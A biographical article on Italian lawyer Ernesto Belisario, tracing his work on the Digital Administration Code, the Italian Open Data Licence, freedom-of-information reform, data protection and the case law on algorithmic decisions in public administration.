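# Ernesto Belisario: career in Italian digital administration law and work on AI regulation

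## Legal training and early work on the Digital Administration Code, 2000–2011

Ernesto Belisario is an Italian lawyer who specialises in digital public administration law, which governs how public bodies keep documents, share data and deal with citizens online. He co-founded the law firm E-Lex. Since late 2023 he has also written regularly on the regulation of artificial intelligence, including in *Legge Zero*, an Italian newsletter on AI, rules and rights that he produces with several co-authors.

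The use of AI in public administration raises questions that administrative lawyers have debated for years. A public office that lets software sort applications or propose decisions needs lawful access to data, a reliable record of the procedure and an official who answers for the result. In 2016 Civitarese Matteucci, in *Digitalisation and Reforms of Public Administration in Italy*, described computer decisions replacing human ones as an extreme but foreseeable outcome, and found it unclear whether Italy's digital reforms had opened the way to it.

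### Education and the first law office

Most dates for Belisario's career up to 2020 come from the *Curriculum vitae* he signed in Rome on 15 September 2020. It carries more weight than an ordinary CV because he signed it as a formal self-declaration, with criminal liability for false statements, but it is still his own account.

Belisario finished secondary school in 1995 in Potenza, the capital of the southern region of Basilicata. He took a law degree at LUISS, a private university in Rome, from 1996 to 2000, then specialised in administrative law at the University of Naples Federico II from 2000 to 2003, completing both with honours. He joined the Potenza bar on 24 July 2003 and the separate roll of lawyers who may plead before Italy's higher courts on 23 October 2015.

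The CV lists Belisario as owner and *avvocato* (the title of a qualified lawyer) of the Studio Legale Belisario from 29 April 2000, more than three years before he entered the bar. It contains no explanation for the discrepancy. The office worked in civil and administrative law, with a particular interest in planning, building and the law of new technologies, until Belisario moved to E-Lex in October 2013.

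Little of Belisario's early published work was about technology. He lists about fourteen pieces for 2004, and all but one deal with routine administrative law, such as competitive examinations for public jobs, the siting of pharmacies and a contractor's right to see confidential reports on building works. The exception is an essay on the electronic register of documents, a subject closely related to the law in which he later specialised.

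### What the Code changed

Italian public offices traditionally worked on paper. A citizen brought or posted a signed application, a clerk entered it in a register, and it passed from desk to desk in a file. If the office needed a fact held by another office, somebody had to fetch a certificate.

Parliament laid the foundation for a different system in Law 59 of 15 March 1997, which recognised the legal value of digital documents as a general principle. According to *Il Codice dell'Amministrazione Digitale* (2024), the later aim was to bring all the rules on electronic administration into a single text. In *Il Codice dell'amministrazione digitale nel processo di semplificazione normativa*, D'Elia and Pietrangelo (2005) counted more than 2,500 legal acts on public-sector computing since the 1950s, most of them secondary rules on single aspects.

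The single text was the Digital Administration Code (CAD), Legislative Decree 82 of 7 March 2005. The government issues legislative decrees under powers delegated by parliament, and they rank as statute. The Code covers documents, data and services.

For documents, the main change was that an electronic file could have the same legal effect as a signed sheet of paper. Since the Code's first version, Article 45 has provided that a document sent to a public body by any electronic means that can establish its source meets the requirement of written form. Fax also qualified as such a means. The sender does not have to send the original afterwards (Carullo 2016).

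The provisions on data depend on a few definitions in Article 1. The *Decreto legislativo 7 marzo 2005, n. 82* (2005) defines a "public datum" as one that anyone may know, and "availability" as the possibility of accessing data without restrictions other than those based on explicit legal rules. The second definition is important because an office that wants to withhold data has to cite a rule and cannot rely on habit.

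The Code framed its duties on services as rights of citizens and businesses. Di Giorgi (2005) listed these rights by article, including a right to make any payment digitally, a right to receive public communications by e-mail and a right to good-quality services. Under the Code, public bodies also had to use technology to widen democratic participation, and the state had to promote computer literacy, especially among people at risk of exclusion.

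### The register as a test case

The register of documents, or *protocollo*, shows how far such rules could go without changing an office. *Il registro di protocollo in Italia agli inizi del XIX secolo* (Penzo Doria, 2010) traces its arrival in the Veneto to the Austrian and French administrations of the early nineteenth century. The University of Padua set one up in 1805. The clerk gives each incoming or outgoing document a number and a date, and notes the sender or recipient and the subject. The entry is evidence of when a document arrived, which can decide whether somebody met a deadline. Registration is not always enough, however. According to the title of another of Belisario's 2004 articles, on resignations from municipal councils, a councillor must present the resignation directly rather than hand a letter in at the register.

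A presidential decree of October 1998 required administrations to draw up plans by the end of 1999 for replacing their paper registers with computer systems. Presidential Decree 445 of 2000, a consolidated text on administrative documents, then set the wider goal of automating every stage in the production, management, distribution and use of an office's data and documents by 1 January 2004.

An office could respond to this by buying a program that issued the numbers, typing in the sender and subject, and continuing to circulate paper. Or it could let registration start a digital process, in which the system stores the document, classifies it, assigns it to the responsible official, links it to the file and keeps it retrievable. The Code's definition of electronic document management covers all of those operations. In *Il Protocollo informatico*, training slides on the website of the archives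 authority for Basilicata, Livraga insists on the second approach, saying that the electronic register is an integrated set of actions on digital and paper documents and that a computer copy of the old register book is not enough. Livraga also describes the system in practice as a hybrid, and puts a question mark after the 2004 date.

In the title of his 2004 essay, Belisario asked whether the electronic register was the automation of a register or a first step towards an electronic administrative procedure. In early 2005 he published an article on the register's effectiveness and its bearing on efficiency and transparency. Lawyers use "effectiveness" (*effettività*) to mean whether a rule operates in practice. He was right to worry about this, because the register needed people as well as software. The government's October 2003 decree on the register has chapters on staff organisation and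 training and provides for an emergency register.

### Why the rules did not change the offices

Commentators at the time disagreed about what was at fault. D'Elia and Pietrangelo, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, mainly blamed the organisation of government. The national e-government programme had produced good results in particular sectors but had not changed the administrative system as a whole. Offices lacked the skills and the habit of working together, and no secure network joined their separate systems. One minister had been given responsibility for technology while another kept responsibility for administrative reform, so projects favoured equipment over reorganisation.

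They also thought the Code might make this worse. The 2000 decree had kept the rules on paper and digital documents together, but the Code took over only the digital rules. Offices still handled both kinds of document, and the split could lead them to treat reorganisation as a by-product of technology, when they should be using technology to support it.

ASTRID, a research foundation on public institutions, objected that the draft contained too many statements of principle about citizens' digital rights and was too rigid elsewhere, since it replaced 32 articles of regulation with 25 articles of statute. A government can amend a regulation much more quickly than a statute when technology changes. In a January 2006 opinion, the Consiglio di Stato, which advises the government on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, recalled its earlier warning that principles needed accompanying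 provisions so that putting them into effect would not depend solely on the will of each administration.

The government came to accept much of this. Its *Relazione illustrativa* (2010) to a major revision of the Code conceded that many provisions had stalled because of inertia in the administrations or an objective shortage of resources. Legislative Decree 235 of 30 December 2010 therefore added firmer obligations. Exchanges between businesses and public bodies were to be exclusively digital. *I principi guida del nuovo CAD* (2011) explained that managers' performance assessments would take into account their work in applying the Code, with incentives and sanctions attached. The revised *Codice dell'Amministrazione Digitale* also gave the register its own article, 40-bis. DigitPA, the public agency then in charge of the technical side, presented the reform in its guide *Il nuovo Codice dell'Amministrazione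 Digitale* (2011) as a set of concrete actions, obligations and deadlines.

Even so, much still depended on later measures. The new article on electronic payments required a ministerial decree to specify which payments it covered and from when, and the rule for businesses also needed a decree to set its timetable. Analysts at the Senato, the upper house of parliament, warned that the revised Code's success would depend largely on prompt and coherent technical rules.

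Use of online public services in Italy remained low under the Code. Citing a European Commission report of June 2015, Civitarese Matteucci put it at little more than 10 per cent, measured by forms submitted. The figure had not changed in five years, while the EU average had risen from 38 to 47 per cent. Low use has other causes besides bad administration, such as lack of internet access, so the figure alone does not show that the Code failed. Civitarese Matteucci concluded that conferring "digital rights" did little, and that reformers should have started with information and the organisation of the bureaucracy.

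### Belisario's writings on the Code

Belisario began publishing on the Code in the year it appeared. For a 2005 commentary edited by Giuseppe Cassano and Carmelo Giurdanella he wrote the entries on four articles:

- Article 50 governs the availability of public bodies' data, including access by one administration to data that another holds.
- Article 51 concerns the security of those data, meaning their accuracy, integrity and confidentiality, and protection against loss or unauthorised access.
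- Article 69 deals with the reuse of software. An administration that owned a program built to its specifications had to give it free of charge, with the source code, to others that asked for it and meant to adapt it, unless it had good reasons to refuse.
- Article 70 provided for a national list of reusable programs, which central administrations had to consider before acquiring new ones.

Articles 50, 69 and 70 cover how public bodies share the data and software they already have. Under the 2020 wording of Article 50, which Fondazione CRUI's *Il ruolo e la valorizzazione dei dati nella PA* (2020) sets out, an administration may use another's data when it needs them for its official tasks. It pays only for extra processing, and title to the data does not change. A municipality that needs a fact a ministry has on file should therefore get it from the ministry instead of asking the citizen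 for a certificate. Reuse of public data by people outside government has separate conditions, and Belisario worked on it later, when he coordinated the group that wrote the Italian Open Data Licence.

The same work led to a longer, fifteen-page essay on the availability of public data in the Code, published in the journal *Informatica e diritto*. In their introduction to that issue, D'Elia and Pietrangelo summarized the first commentaries, including the journal's essays and the Cassano and Giurdanella volume. They reported that the commentators judged the minister's work worthwhile but found shortcomings, both fundamental and of detail. Their summary describes the commentators as a group, so Belisario may not have shared all of these views.

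Belisario continued to publish on digital administration as the Code grew. De Giovanni (2005), head of the legislative office of the government's innovation department, described plans to move the rules on the public connectivity system, the shared network for administrations, into the Code. Belisario contributed an essay on that system to another commentary in 2007. Maggioli, a publisher that supplies local government, published his book *La Nuova Pubblica Amministrazione Digitale* ("The New Digital Public Administration") in 2009, and in 2010 he co-edited a volume on public bodies' websites.

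The 2010 revision of the Code brought Belisario a wider audience. On 28 January and 5 February 2011 he published comments on the new text in *Guida agli Enti Locali*, a local-government periodical of the newspaper group Il Sole 24 Ore. He also prepared an edition of the revised Code, *Il Codice dell'Amministrazione Digitale*, for Forum PA, which organises events and publishes for the public sector. The edition marks each amendment in bold and includes a note that the text is unofficial. It is a practical reference for people who have to apply the law and takes no position on the argument over rights and organisation.

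Belisario's own CV lists many working groups and advisory posts, but no role in drafting the Digital Administration Code. D'Elia and Pietrangelo attribute the preparation of the 2005 text to the innovation department in the prime minister's office, where De Giovanni's staff also worked on the first corrections.

### Teaching and advice to offices

Belisario's CV documents a long effort to explain the rules to those who had to follow them. From 2003 he was on the list of lecturers and consultants of Formez, the public body that trains Italian civil servants. His projects there included computerising the register and digitalising administrative work in regional governments and schools.

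From 2005 to 2012 he taught on contract at the University of Basilicata, in the engineering faculty and on master's and specialisation courses. He taught planning, public works and building law as well as the law of new technologies, the same mix as in his law office. In 2011 and 2012 he taught the Digital Administration Code at the Scuola superiore della Pubblica Amministrazione, the government's school for officials, in courses on the life cycle of digital documents.

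In 2011 he also became an expert for "ANCI Risponde", a service that answers legal questions from Italian municipalities. He answered questions on subjects ranging from the Code and its technical rules to municipal websites, and continued to take questions on building and planning.

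## Open data, transparency and advisory work for government, 2011–2018

The articles of the Code that Belisario annotated in 2005 mostly concern the data one public office may get from another. Open data is for people outside government, such as a programmer building an app with a city's bus timetables or a journalist combining hospital statistics from several regions. Data count as open when they come in a reusable format and under a licence that lets anyone use and share them. Belisario worked on the licence rather than the technical question of format.

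### Why public data needed a licence

If a municipality puts its timetables on its website with no terms of use, anyone can read them, but a programmer cannot be sure of having the right to copy them. Copyright protects maps, texts and images. A separate European right, the *sui generis* right, protects whoever has invested substantially in assembling a database, so others may not extract large parts of it without permission. Both rights apply even without a notice on the page. According to the preamble to the *Italian Open Data License v2.0*, as posted on the website of ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, users may do only what the licence or the law expressly allows. A business that builds a product on unlicensed data therefore risks a later objection from the owner.

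For this reason Open Knowledge International, a non-profit organisation that promotes open data, counts data as open only if they carry an explicit licence that meets the Open Definition standard. The University of Trento's *Open data and licenses* rules out any licence that forbids commercial use or modified versions, so a spreadsheet that an office publishes for "non-commercial use only" is not open data.

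Belisario asked in the title of a December 2011 article whether open data was becoming a right. De Robbio explains in *Dati aperti nella Pubblica Amministrazione tra crescita e trasparenza* that, from 18 March 2013, amendments to the Code introduced the principle of "open by default", under which an administration's data had to be open unless a licence provided otherwise. Licences remained useful because the new default did not settle how users should credit the source or who was responsible for mistakes in the data.

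### The Italian Open Data Licence and the handbook

Belisario coordinated the working group that wrote the Italian Open Data Licence (IODL), a role he lists in his CV without a date or a version number. Version 2.0 is a contract under Italian law between the body that releases the data and whoever uses them. The permission is free, worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable and non-exclusive. A user may copy, distribute, extract and republish the data, combine them with other data, and do all this for profit. In return the user has to:

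- name the source and the body that released the data, with a copy of the licence or a link to it where possible;
- avoid any suggestion that the reused data are official or that the body approves of the use;
- take reasonable steps to ensure that the reuse misleads nobody and does not misrepresent the data.

A user who breaks one of these conditions loses the rights automatically, without any notice.

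Other clauses protect the office. It supplies the data "as is", without guaranteeing their accuracy, and is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. It may also stop distributing the data or move to another licence, but people who already hold the data keep their rights because the permission is irrevocable. These terms address worries an official might have about releasing a file, but they give somebody who builds a service on it no assurance that the figures are right or that next year's will appear.

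The licence also does not override data protection law. If a file contains people's names, a user still needs a lawful basis for processing them.

The two versions differ mainly in their terms for adapted data. Version 1.0 required anyone who published an adaptation to release it on the same or compatible terms, a condition known as share-alike. A company that merged a region's hotel register with its own customer reviews and published the result would have had to release the whole database on those terms. Under version 2.0, it only has to meet the conditions above.

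Share-alike keeps improvements available to everyone, but it makes datasets harder to combine, because two such licences can each require the combined dataset to carry their own terms. Version 1.0 dealt with this by naming compatible licences. Costa (2013), in *Italian Open Data licenses*, a message to a mailing list on the Open Definition, listed them as the Creative Commons share-alike licences and the Open Database License, from specified versions onwards. He described version 2.0 as an "attribution" licence, whose data people could reuse under either attribution or share-alike terms. Costa also pointed out that this explanation appeared in the licence's FAQ and not in the licence itself, which is the text that binds the parties.

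In October 2011 the Ministry for Public Administration and Innovation published a handbook on how to open public bodies' data. Belisario was in the group that wrote it, and Formez, where he had long taught, edited it. The handbook carried a Creative Commons share-alike licence instead of the IODL, and the publisher Ledizioni later reused part of it in a book on similar terms. Belisario also published his own book on the subject in 2011, *Come si fa Open Data* ("How to Do Open Data"), and worked on the ministry's April 2012 handbook on public bodies and social media.

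### Associations, monitoring and the campaign for access

A licence is useful only for data that an office releases. People had to request everything else, and Italian law gave most of them no right to an answer. Since 1990, they could see administrative documents only if they had a "concrete, current and direct" interest in them. Welforum, a social policy website, gives the example of a company that requests the papers of a tender in which it took part. A resident who only wanted to know how the town had run the tender did not qualify. Legislative Decree 33 of 2013 added only a right to demand the publication of information that offices were already legally required to put online.

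Belisario began by teaching people to use the existing rules on access to information. His publications include *Legal Leaks*, a manual for citizens and journalists, which the association Diritto di Sapere ("Right to Know") published in 2013. The International Journalism Festival's *LegalLeaks and Chiedi how to use right to access for journalism* lists him among the speakers at a workshop on getting documents, data and recordings from public bodies for an investigative report.

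Belisario co-founded and was president of the Italian Association for Open Government, which wanted public bodies to be transparent, accountable and open to participation. The International Journalism Festival's *Ernesto Belisario* records one of its events, DataCamp 2012, a meeting on open data for public institutions, developers and journalists. He was also a founding member of Wikitalia, another association in the field, and a founder and secretary general of the Istituto per le Politiche dell'Innovazione, an innovation policy institute.

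In two other roles, Belisario checked the government's work. According to Personal Democracy Forum's *Ernesto Belisario*, he was lead researcher for Italy in 2013 on the Open Data Barometer, the Web Foundation's international comparison of open data policies and their results. He knew the field well, but he was assessing a policy to which he had contributed a licence and a handbook. He also belonged to the civil society group that monitored Italy's action plan under the Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international body whose member governments adopt such plans and accept outside scrutiny of them. Internationally, he joined the OGP's working group on open data and became a steward of the International Open Data Charter.

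Meanwhile, campaigners were collecting evidence that the access rules did not work. *The Silent State* (Menapace, Napolitano and colleagues, 2013) describes the first national test of its kind, in which volunteers sent access requests to Italian public bodies. According to Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, over 70 per cent of the more than 300 requests never received a reply, and only 12 per cent received a satisfactory one. The groups behind the test wanted a new law and decided for themselves which replies were satisfactory, but the number of missing replies depended little on their judgement. Under the 1990 law, thirty days of silence counted as a refusal, so an office could turn down a request by doing nothing.

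In the summer of 2014, more than 30 organisations launched Foia4Italy, a campaign for an Italian freedom of information act (FOIA). Its central demand, as Lopez Curzi described it during the campaign, was a right to information for everyone, not only those "directly affected". Belisario was general counsel of Agorà Digitale, a digital rights association that belonged to the campaign. In April 2015, sixty days before the draft act was due in parliament, he discussed it on a panel in Perugia with the member of parliament Anna Ascani and campaigners from Italy and Spain. The programme in Access Info Europe's *An Italian FOIA* (2015) gives his affiliation as the Open Government Observatory.

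### From monitor to adviser

By then he already had a seat inside government. His CV lists four appointments:

- September 2014 to September 2016: member of the permanent table on innovation and the Italian digital agenda, at the prime minister's office.
- June to December 2016: expert on digital citizenship and open government at the Department of Public Administration.
- From June 2016: member of the department's OGP team.
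- May 2017 to June 2018: adviser to the Minister for Simplification and Public Administration.

The dates come from Belisario's own account. The Open Government Partnership's *Ernesto Belisario* confirms that he was a member of the Italian team but does not give the date he joined.

Belisario's move from campaigner to adviser was gradual. He had worked on a ministry handbook in 2011, and he sat on the permanent table while speaking publicly about the draft access law. The OGP appointment was a sharper change, because the team worked for the government whose promises the monitoring group existed to check. Someone who knows where earlier plans failed is useful to such a team but can no longer judge its work independently.

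The minister was Marianna Madia, who had held the post under Matteo Renzi. Paolo Gentiloni kept her on after Renzi resigned over the lost constitutional referendum of December 2016, and Gentiloni's government completed Renzi's administrative reform without substantial changes (Pommier Vincelli, 2017). By the time Belisario became her adviser, the main choices had been made, and much of the remaining work was getting offices to apply them.

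He also took on shorter assignments. He gave legal advice on Open Expo, which published data about the 2015 world's fair in Milan, and on OpenCantieri, the infrastructure ministry's project on public works. He coordinated the group that drafted Lombardy's open government plan. In 2014 he advised on the Georgian government's portal for petitions and consultations as a legal expert on a project run by USAID, the United States development agency.

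### Generalised civic access

The access law came out of Madia's reform. In Law 124 of 2015, parliament instructed the government to amend both the Code and the 2013 transparency decree, according to Pagnanelli's *Accesso, accessibilità, Open Data*. The first draft of the access rules disappointed the campaigners because it still let offices refuse requests by not replying, and its exceptions were vague. The Consiglio di Stato also criticised the lack of a penalty for failing to reply. Stati Generali dell'Innovazione, an innovation policy association, feared that the draft might even reduce transparency, and reported that Foia4Italy had relaunched its petition.

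Belisario was on another Perugia panel in April 2016, two months before he joined the department. Access Info Europe's *Panel discussions on Italian FOIA* (2016) reports that Helen Darbishire, the organisation's director, said there that the law was a great advance for Italy but still fell well behind international standards. She accepted that privacy needed protection but thought offices could abuse the exceptions, and she wanted adequate deadlines, free access and a clearer text.

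The government met some of these objections in Legislative Decree 97 of 25 May 2016. Unanswered requests no longer counted as refused, and the decree made clear that the right covered documents as well as data. According to Felicità Pubblica, a news site on social issues, Foia4Italy welcomed the decree for recognising access to information as a right of citizenship and claimed part of the credit, citing two years of pressure.

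The new right, generalised civic access, took effect on 23 December 2016. Anyone, including foreigners, businesses and journalists, may use it without giving a reason. It covers data and documents that a public body already holds, so an office need not carry out new research. *Exploring patterns of implementation of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a study of 307 Italian municipalities, notes that requests are free. An office may, however, recover the cost of copying. The older rights remain in force. For example, a bidder who wants the file on a tender can still rely on the 1990 law, which may give fuller access to a person with a direct interest.

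The office has thirty days to reply and must give reasons for a refusal. If disclosure could harm a third party, such as a company named in the file, the office must first notify that party, which has ten days to object. The thirty-day period is suspended in the meantime. An applicant who is refused or gets no answer can ask the body's transparency officer to review the case within twenty days, and can also go to the regional administrative court.

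Article 5-bis of the transparency decree contains two kinds of exception. Under the absolute exceptions, an office must refuse a request if the material is a state secret or another law forbids disclosure. Under the others, it may refuse only if disclosure would cause concrete harm to a protected interest. These interests may be public, such as security, defence, international relations, criminal investigations and inspections, or private, namely personal data, correspondence and commercial interests. If the problem affects only part of a document, the office must release the rest. *Come funziona il Foia in Italia* (Marotta, 2019) gives a separate chapter to vague or very large requests, which are a further difficulty.

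Much depends on how officials judge that harm. In July 2017, Madia's department, the Dipartimento della funzione pubblica, issued its *FAQ sul FOIA*, which barred offices from using internal regulations to add their own exclusions.

Belisario promoted the new right of civic access among journalists and taught it to officials. In 2017 he was the only named speaker at an International Journalism Festival session on using it to check facts. The festival's programme text, *FOIA against fake news*, describes the law as a "Copernican Revolution" and a "tremendously powerful tool for journalists". The text is unsigned, so the praise may be the organisers' rather than his. The session also covered what the law excludes and what to do when a request is ignored or refused, which suggests that he expected journalists to meet both responses. From 2017 he taught civic access at the Scuola Nazionale dell'Amministrazione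 (SNA), the national school for officials. In May 2018 he was a discussant at its seminar on lessons from the United Kingdom, where two managers from the British information regulator spoke. He was still advising Madia, but the seminar programme, SNA's *La prospettiva comparata del FOIA* (2018), describes him only as a "FOIA expert".

Some journalists and their lawyers were less impressed. Madia had promised that anyone could ask for documents and obtain them within a month. An article on the website of FNSI, the Italian journalists' union, contrasts that promise with the law's exceptions and says that it had only "seemed" a revolution. In *Access to public documents. Why is FOIA a disappointment for journalism*, Di Pietro, who coordinates a legal aid service for journalists, thought the law brought more benefits to citizens but might endanger journalists' right to publish data without the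 consent of the people concerned. The law was written mainly to govern access to documents rather than the freedom to publish their contents.

People still use the right. The *Registro accessi FOIA II sem. 2025* of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (the prime minister's office) records a request of 5 December 2025 for an opinion on public employees unfit for service, which the Department of Public Administration granted thirteen days later. The department also granted two requests of 29 October for inspection documents, one in twelve days and the other in twenty-eight. These few cases come from the department responsible for the policy, and a small municipality may do worse.

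### The 2017 revision of the Code

Madia regarded digitalisation as the core of her reform, and Civitarese Matteucci quotes her calling it "the means to change the State at long last". The government amended the Code in 2016 and again through Legislative Decree 217 of 13 December 2017, while Belisario was advising the minister.

Under the 2017 decree, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) adopts the technical rules as guidelines after a public consultation. This makes the rules easier to update than when ministerial decrees set them. AgID (2023) later published its open data rules as guidelines too, though under the separate law on the reuse of public information.

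The decree also created a single digital ombudsman at AgID, to whom citizens can report breaches of the Code. The 2016 version had required every administration to appoint its own. A new Article 50-ter introduced a national platform for sharing data between administrations. Belisario had written about such sharing in his 2005 commentary on Article 50. His CV gives only the title and dates of his post with the minister and does not mention any part in drafting the revision.

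## The E-Lex law firm, data protection and automated decisions, 2013–2023

Belisario kept practising law while he advised the government. He had become a partner in E-Lex on 1 October 2013, and his CV shows no break in the partnership during his government posts.

### A firm for technology law

E-Lex was formed when several computer and technology law practices in Italy and elsewhere in Europe merged. Its full name, E-Lex Belisario Scorza Riccio & Partners, came from Belisario, Guido Scorza and Giovanni Maria Riccio. The starting date is uncertain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025) gives 2011 as the year Scorza founded the firm, two years before Belisario became a partner. Both dates may be right if the practices merged in stages.

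In a profile on the website of Venis, the city of Venice's IT company, E-Lex presented itself as a young "boutique" firm for clients from multinationals to start-ups and public administrations. It offered legal advice, litigation, training, legal information and help with institutional relations and lobbying. Its fields included privacy, telecommunications, intellectual property, digital administration and public tenders. The firm claimed a network of more than a hundred professionals in Italy and abroad.

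Belisario's 2020 CV lists the main clients he had served over the previous eight years, either on his own or as a partner. They include AgID, the agency that issues technical rules for public bodies, and bodies that have to follow those rules, such as the culture ministry, the regions of Lombardy, Tuscany and Piedmont, the province of Bolzano and the city of Cagliari. Several other clients are publicly owned technology companies, such as Sogei, which runs the tax administration's systems, and InfoCamere, which runs the business register for the chambers of commerce. He advised his clients on electronic documents, digital procedures, open data, transparency and privacy. The list has no dates for individual clients, so it does not show whom he was advising while he worked for the minister.

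### Guido Scorza and the data protection authority

Scorza also went into government, joining the Digital Team on 31 October 2016 to handle Italian and EU regulation. The team was a group of specialists working for the prime minister's office under Diego Piacentini. The post was due to last until the end of 2019 and paid €75,000 a year. Scorza wrote in his profile on the team's website, *Guido Scorza*, that he had asked his partners at E-Lex to be patient because he would be less available. He might also have to stay out of cases connected with the team's work.

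He left the firm when he joined the four-member board of the Garante, the Italian data protection authority. *Scheda relatore/moderatore* (2024), a speaker's biography from Istat, the national statistics institute, describes him as a member of the Garante's board and a founding partner of E-Lex.

In November 2025 *Report*, an investigative programme on the public channel Rai 3, accused the board's members of conflicts of interest and closeness to politics. Its questions about Scorza concerned his former firm, E-Lex. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the programme claimed that about a dozen public and private companies assisted by the firm had matters pending before the authority. This raises the question of whether Scorza took part in those cases, but it does not show that any client received favourable treatment.

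Finance police searched the authority's headquarters on 15 January 2026. According to Reuters (2026), Rome prosecutors were investigating the president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption. In *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, Cimmarusti quotes the prosecutors' theory that the board imposed only a formal sanction on ITA Airways for irregularities in its data handling, and that the members received executive-class cards worth €6,000 each. The prosecutors noted that Stefano Aterno, a lawyer at E-Lex, had been ITA's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023, and that Scorza's wife was still a partner in the firm. Cimmarusti names only the four board members as suspects and does not mention Belisario.

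Stanzione said he was calm. Scorza resigned soon after the search. In his resignation statement, he denied any responsibility for the alleged matters and said he was leaving so that the authority could regain public trust. He also called the journalists' and prosecutors' inquiries "right, useful, and democratically valuable".

In March 2026 the authority fined ITA €1 million for breaches of privacy law and another €190,000 over a review of three executives' email accounts, according to MLex's *ITA, Alitalia fined total €1.4m for data protection breaches in Italy* (2026). MLex's summary does not link the fines to the irregularities in the prosecutors' case. Scorza's seat was still empty on 2 July, when Stanzione told parliament that filling it was urgent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*.

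### The work of a data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It requires public bodies, except courts acting in their judicial role, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who may be an employee or an outside professional. Private organisations need one only in certain cases, for example if their main business involves monitoring people on a large scale.

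If a municipality wants to take housing benefit applications online, for example, the DPO advises on which data it may request and whether the project needs a formal risk assessment. Once the service is running, the DPO checks that staff follow the rules, answers residents' questions about their data and deals with the Garante. The municipality still makes the decisions and remains liable for them. It may not tell the DPO what conclusion to reach, or dismiss the DPO for doing the job. The DPO may not hold another post that involves deciding how the municipality uses personal data, because he would then be checking his own decisions.

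By September 2020 Belisario was data protection officer for the municipality of Olbia in Sardinia, the Potenza bar, the journalists' professional body in Basilicata, and Basilicata's land reclamation consortium and agricultural development agency. He also served Venis, the Veritas group and an agency of the Rome chamber of commerce.

In 2018 he edited a commentary on the GDPR with Riccio and Scorza for the legal publisher Ipsoa. He wrote the entries on Articles 15 and 16, which give people rights over their personal data.

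Article 15 lets a person ask any organisation whether it holds data about them and, if so, obtain a copy. The organisation must also disclose why it uses the data, who receives them, how long it will keep them and where it got them. It normally has one month to respond. Personal data are one of the grounds for refusing a generalised civic access request, whereas Article 15 entitles applicants to data because the data are about them.

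Under Article 16 the person can have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right covers facts such as a date of birth or the length of a job, but it does not let an unsuccessful candidate rewrite an examiner's opinion.

Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences when software alone takes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law with safeguards authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

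### Teaching

Belisario's contract at the University of Basilicata ended in 2012, but he continued to teach elsewhere. His CV lists specialisation and master's courses on digitalisation and the prevention of corruption at Sapienza in Rome, Federico II in Naples, the Università Cattolica and the universities of Salento, Genoa and Udine. It does not give their dates or length, so some may have been single modules or seminars.

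Between 2017 and 2019 Belisario was the academic head of a short master's course for the publisher Maggioli, which ran six times, in Bologna, Rome, Milan, Verona and Cagliari. It trained "digital transition managers", the officials whom the Digital Administration Code requires every administration to put in charge of its move to digital working. From 2012 he was also on a list of lecturers who taught chamber of commerce staff about electronic documents.

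### The chapter on algorithmic legality

Belisario's first documented work on AI is a chapter he wrote with Francesca Ricciulli, *Legalità algoritmica e vizi procedimentali* ("Algorithmic Legality and Procedural Defects"). It is the seventh of 23 chapters in Pacini Editore's *Intelligenza artificiale per la pubblica amministrazione* ("Artificial Intelligence for Public Administration"). The book probably dates from 2023, because it covers that year's public contracts code and refers to the EU's AI Act as a proposal. Another contributor is De Giovanni, whose office worked on the Digital Administration Code in 2005.

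The chapter first distinguishes two kinds of procedure. In a computerised procedure, officials receive, file and sign documents electronically but make the decision themselves, whereas in an algorithmic procedure software produces some or all of the decision. Belisario had asked in 2004 whether the electronic register was a first step towards an electronic procedure, and an algorithmic procedure goes further than that. The chapter then covers the case law, under headings for three principles and for data protection, and ends with algorithmic legality, the conditions under which a decision made with software is lawful.

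In one recruitment case, a municipality uses software to rank applicants for an accountant's post. Under the notice, each year of relevant experience is worth two points. One applicant has four years, two of them part-time, but the program counts only full-time contracts and gives her four points instead of eight. She finishes with 68 points instead of 72 and loses to an applicant with 71. The municipality sends her a refusal that contains only her total and the successful applicant's.

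Italian law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but in competitions for public jobs a numerical mark has often been enough. Belisario had commented on a ruling to that effect in 2004, in a note whose title states that such a mark needs no further reasons. A mark can serve as a reason if a board of examiners awarded it under published criteria, because the candidate can compare the mark with the criteria. Here the rule about part-time work is only in the program, not in the notice, and possibly nobody at the municipality knows about it.

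### What the courts decided

The leading cases arose from the school reform of 2015. The education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country, and some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearer home. In 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the program's source code. The same court went much further in judgment 9224 of September 2018, holding that software could assist officials but not replace their assessment, because an administration that left the decision to an algorithm would be giving up its function. It repeated this position in 2019. Musselli (2020), in *La decisione amministrativa nell'età degli algoritmi*, found some scepticism about fully automated procedures in these early rulings.

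The Consiglio di Stato, which hears appeals from the regional courts, was more favourable to software. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019 it accepted that automation suits large, standardised procedures and can make them faster and more impartial. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, held to the same standards as any other rule. People must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how it reaches a result and what it prioritises, and judges must be able to review it in full. The teachers won because nobody could understand how the program had distributed the posts.

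Judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019 set out the three principles that Belisario and Ricciulli use as headings, and judgment 881 of February 2020 repeated them:

- **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive an intelligible account of how it works. The software supplier's wish for confidentiality does not override this right.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A human being must be able to check the automated result and either confirm or reject it.
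- **Non-discrimination.** The administration must correct errors in the data and the method, and prevent discriminatory effects.

In the December judgment, the court also saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, in which an official has to weigh interests as well as apply a fixed rule. This went far beyond the teachers' assignments, and the court had no detailed legislation on the subject to rely on. Pietrangelo and Nannipieri call the judges "substitutes" in the title of *Intelligenza artificiale e pubbliche amministrazioni*. Parliament and government later wrote the three principles into Article 30 of the 2023 contracts code, which applies only to public contracts.

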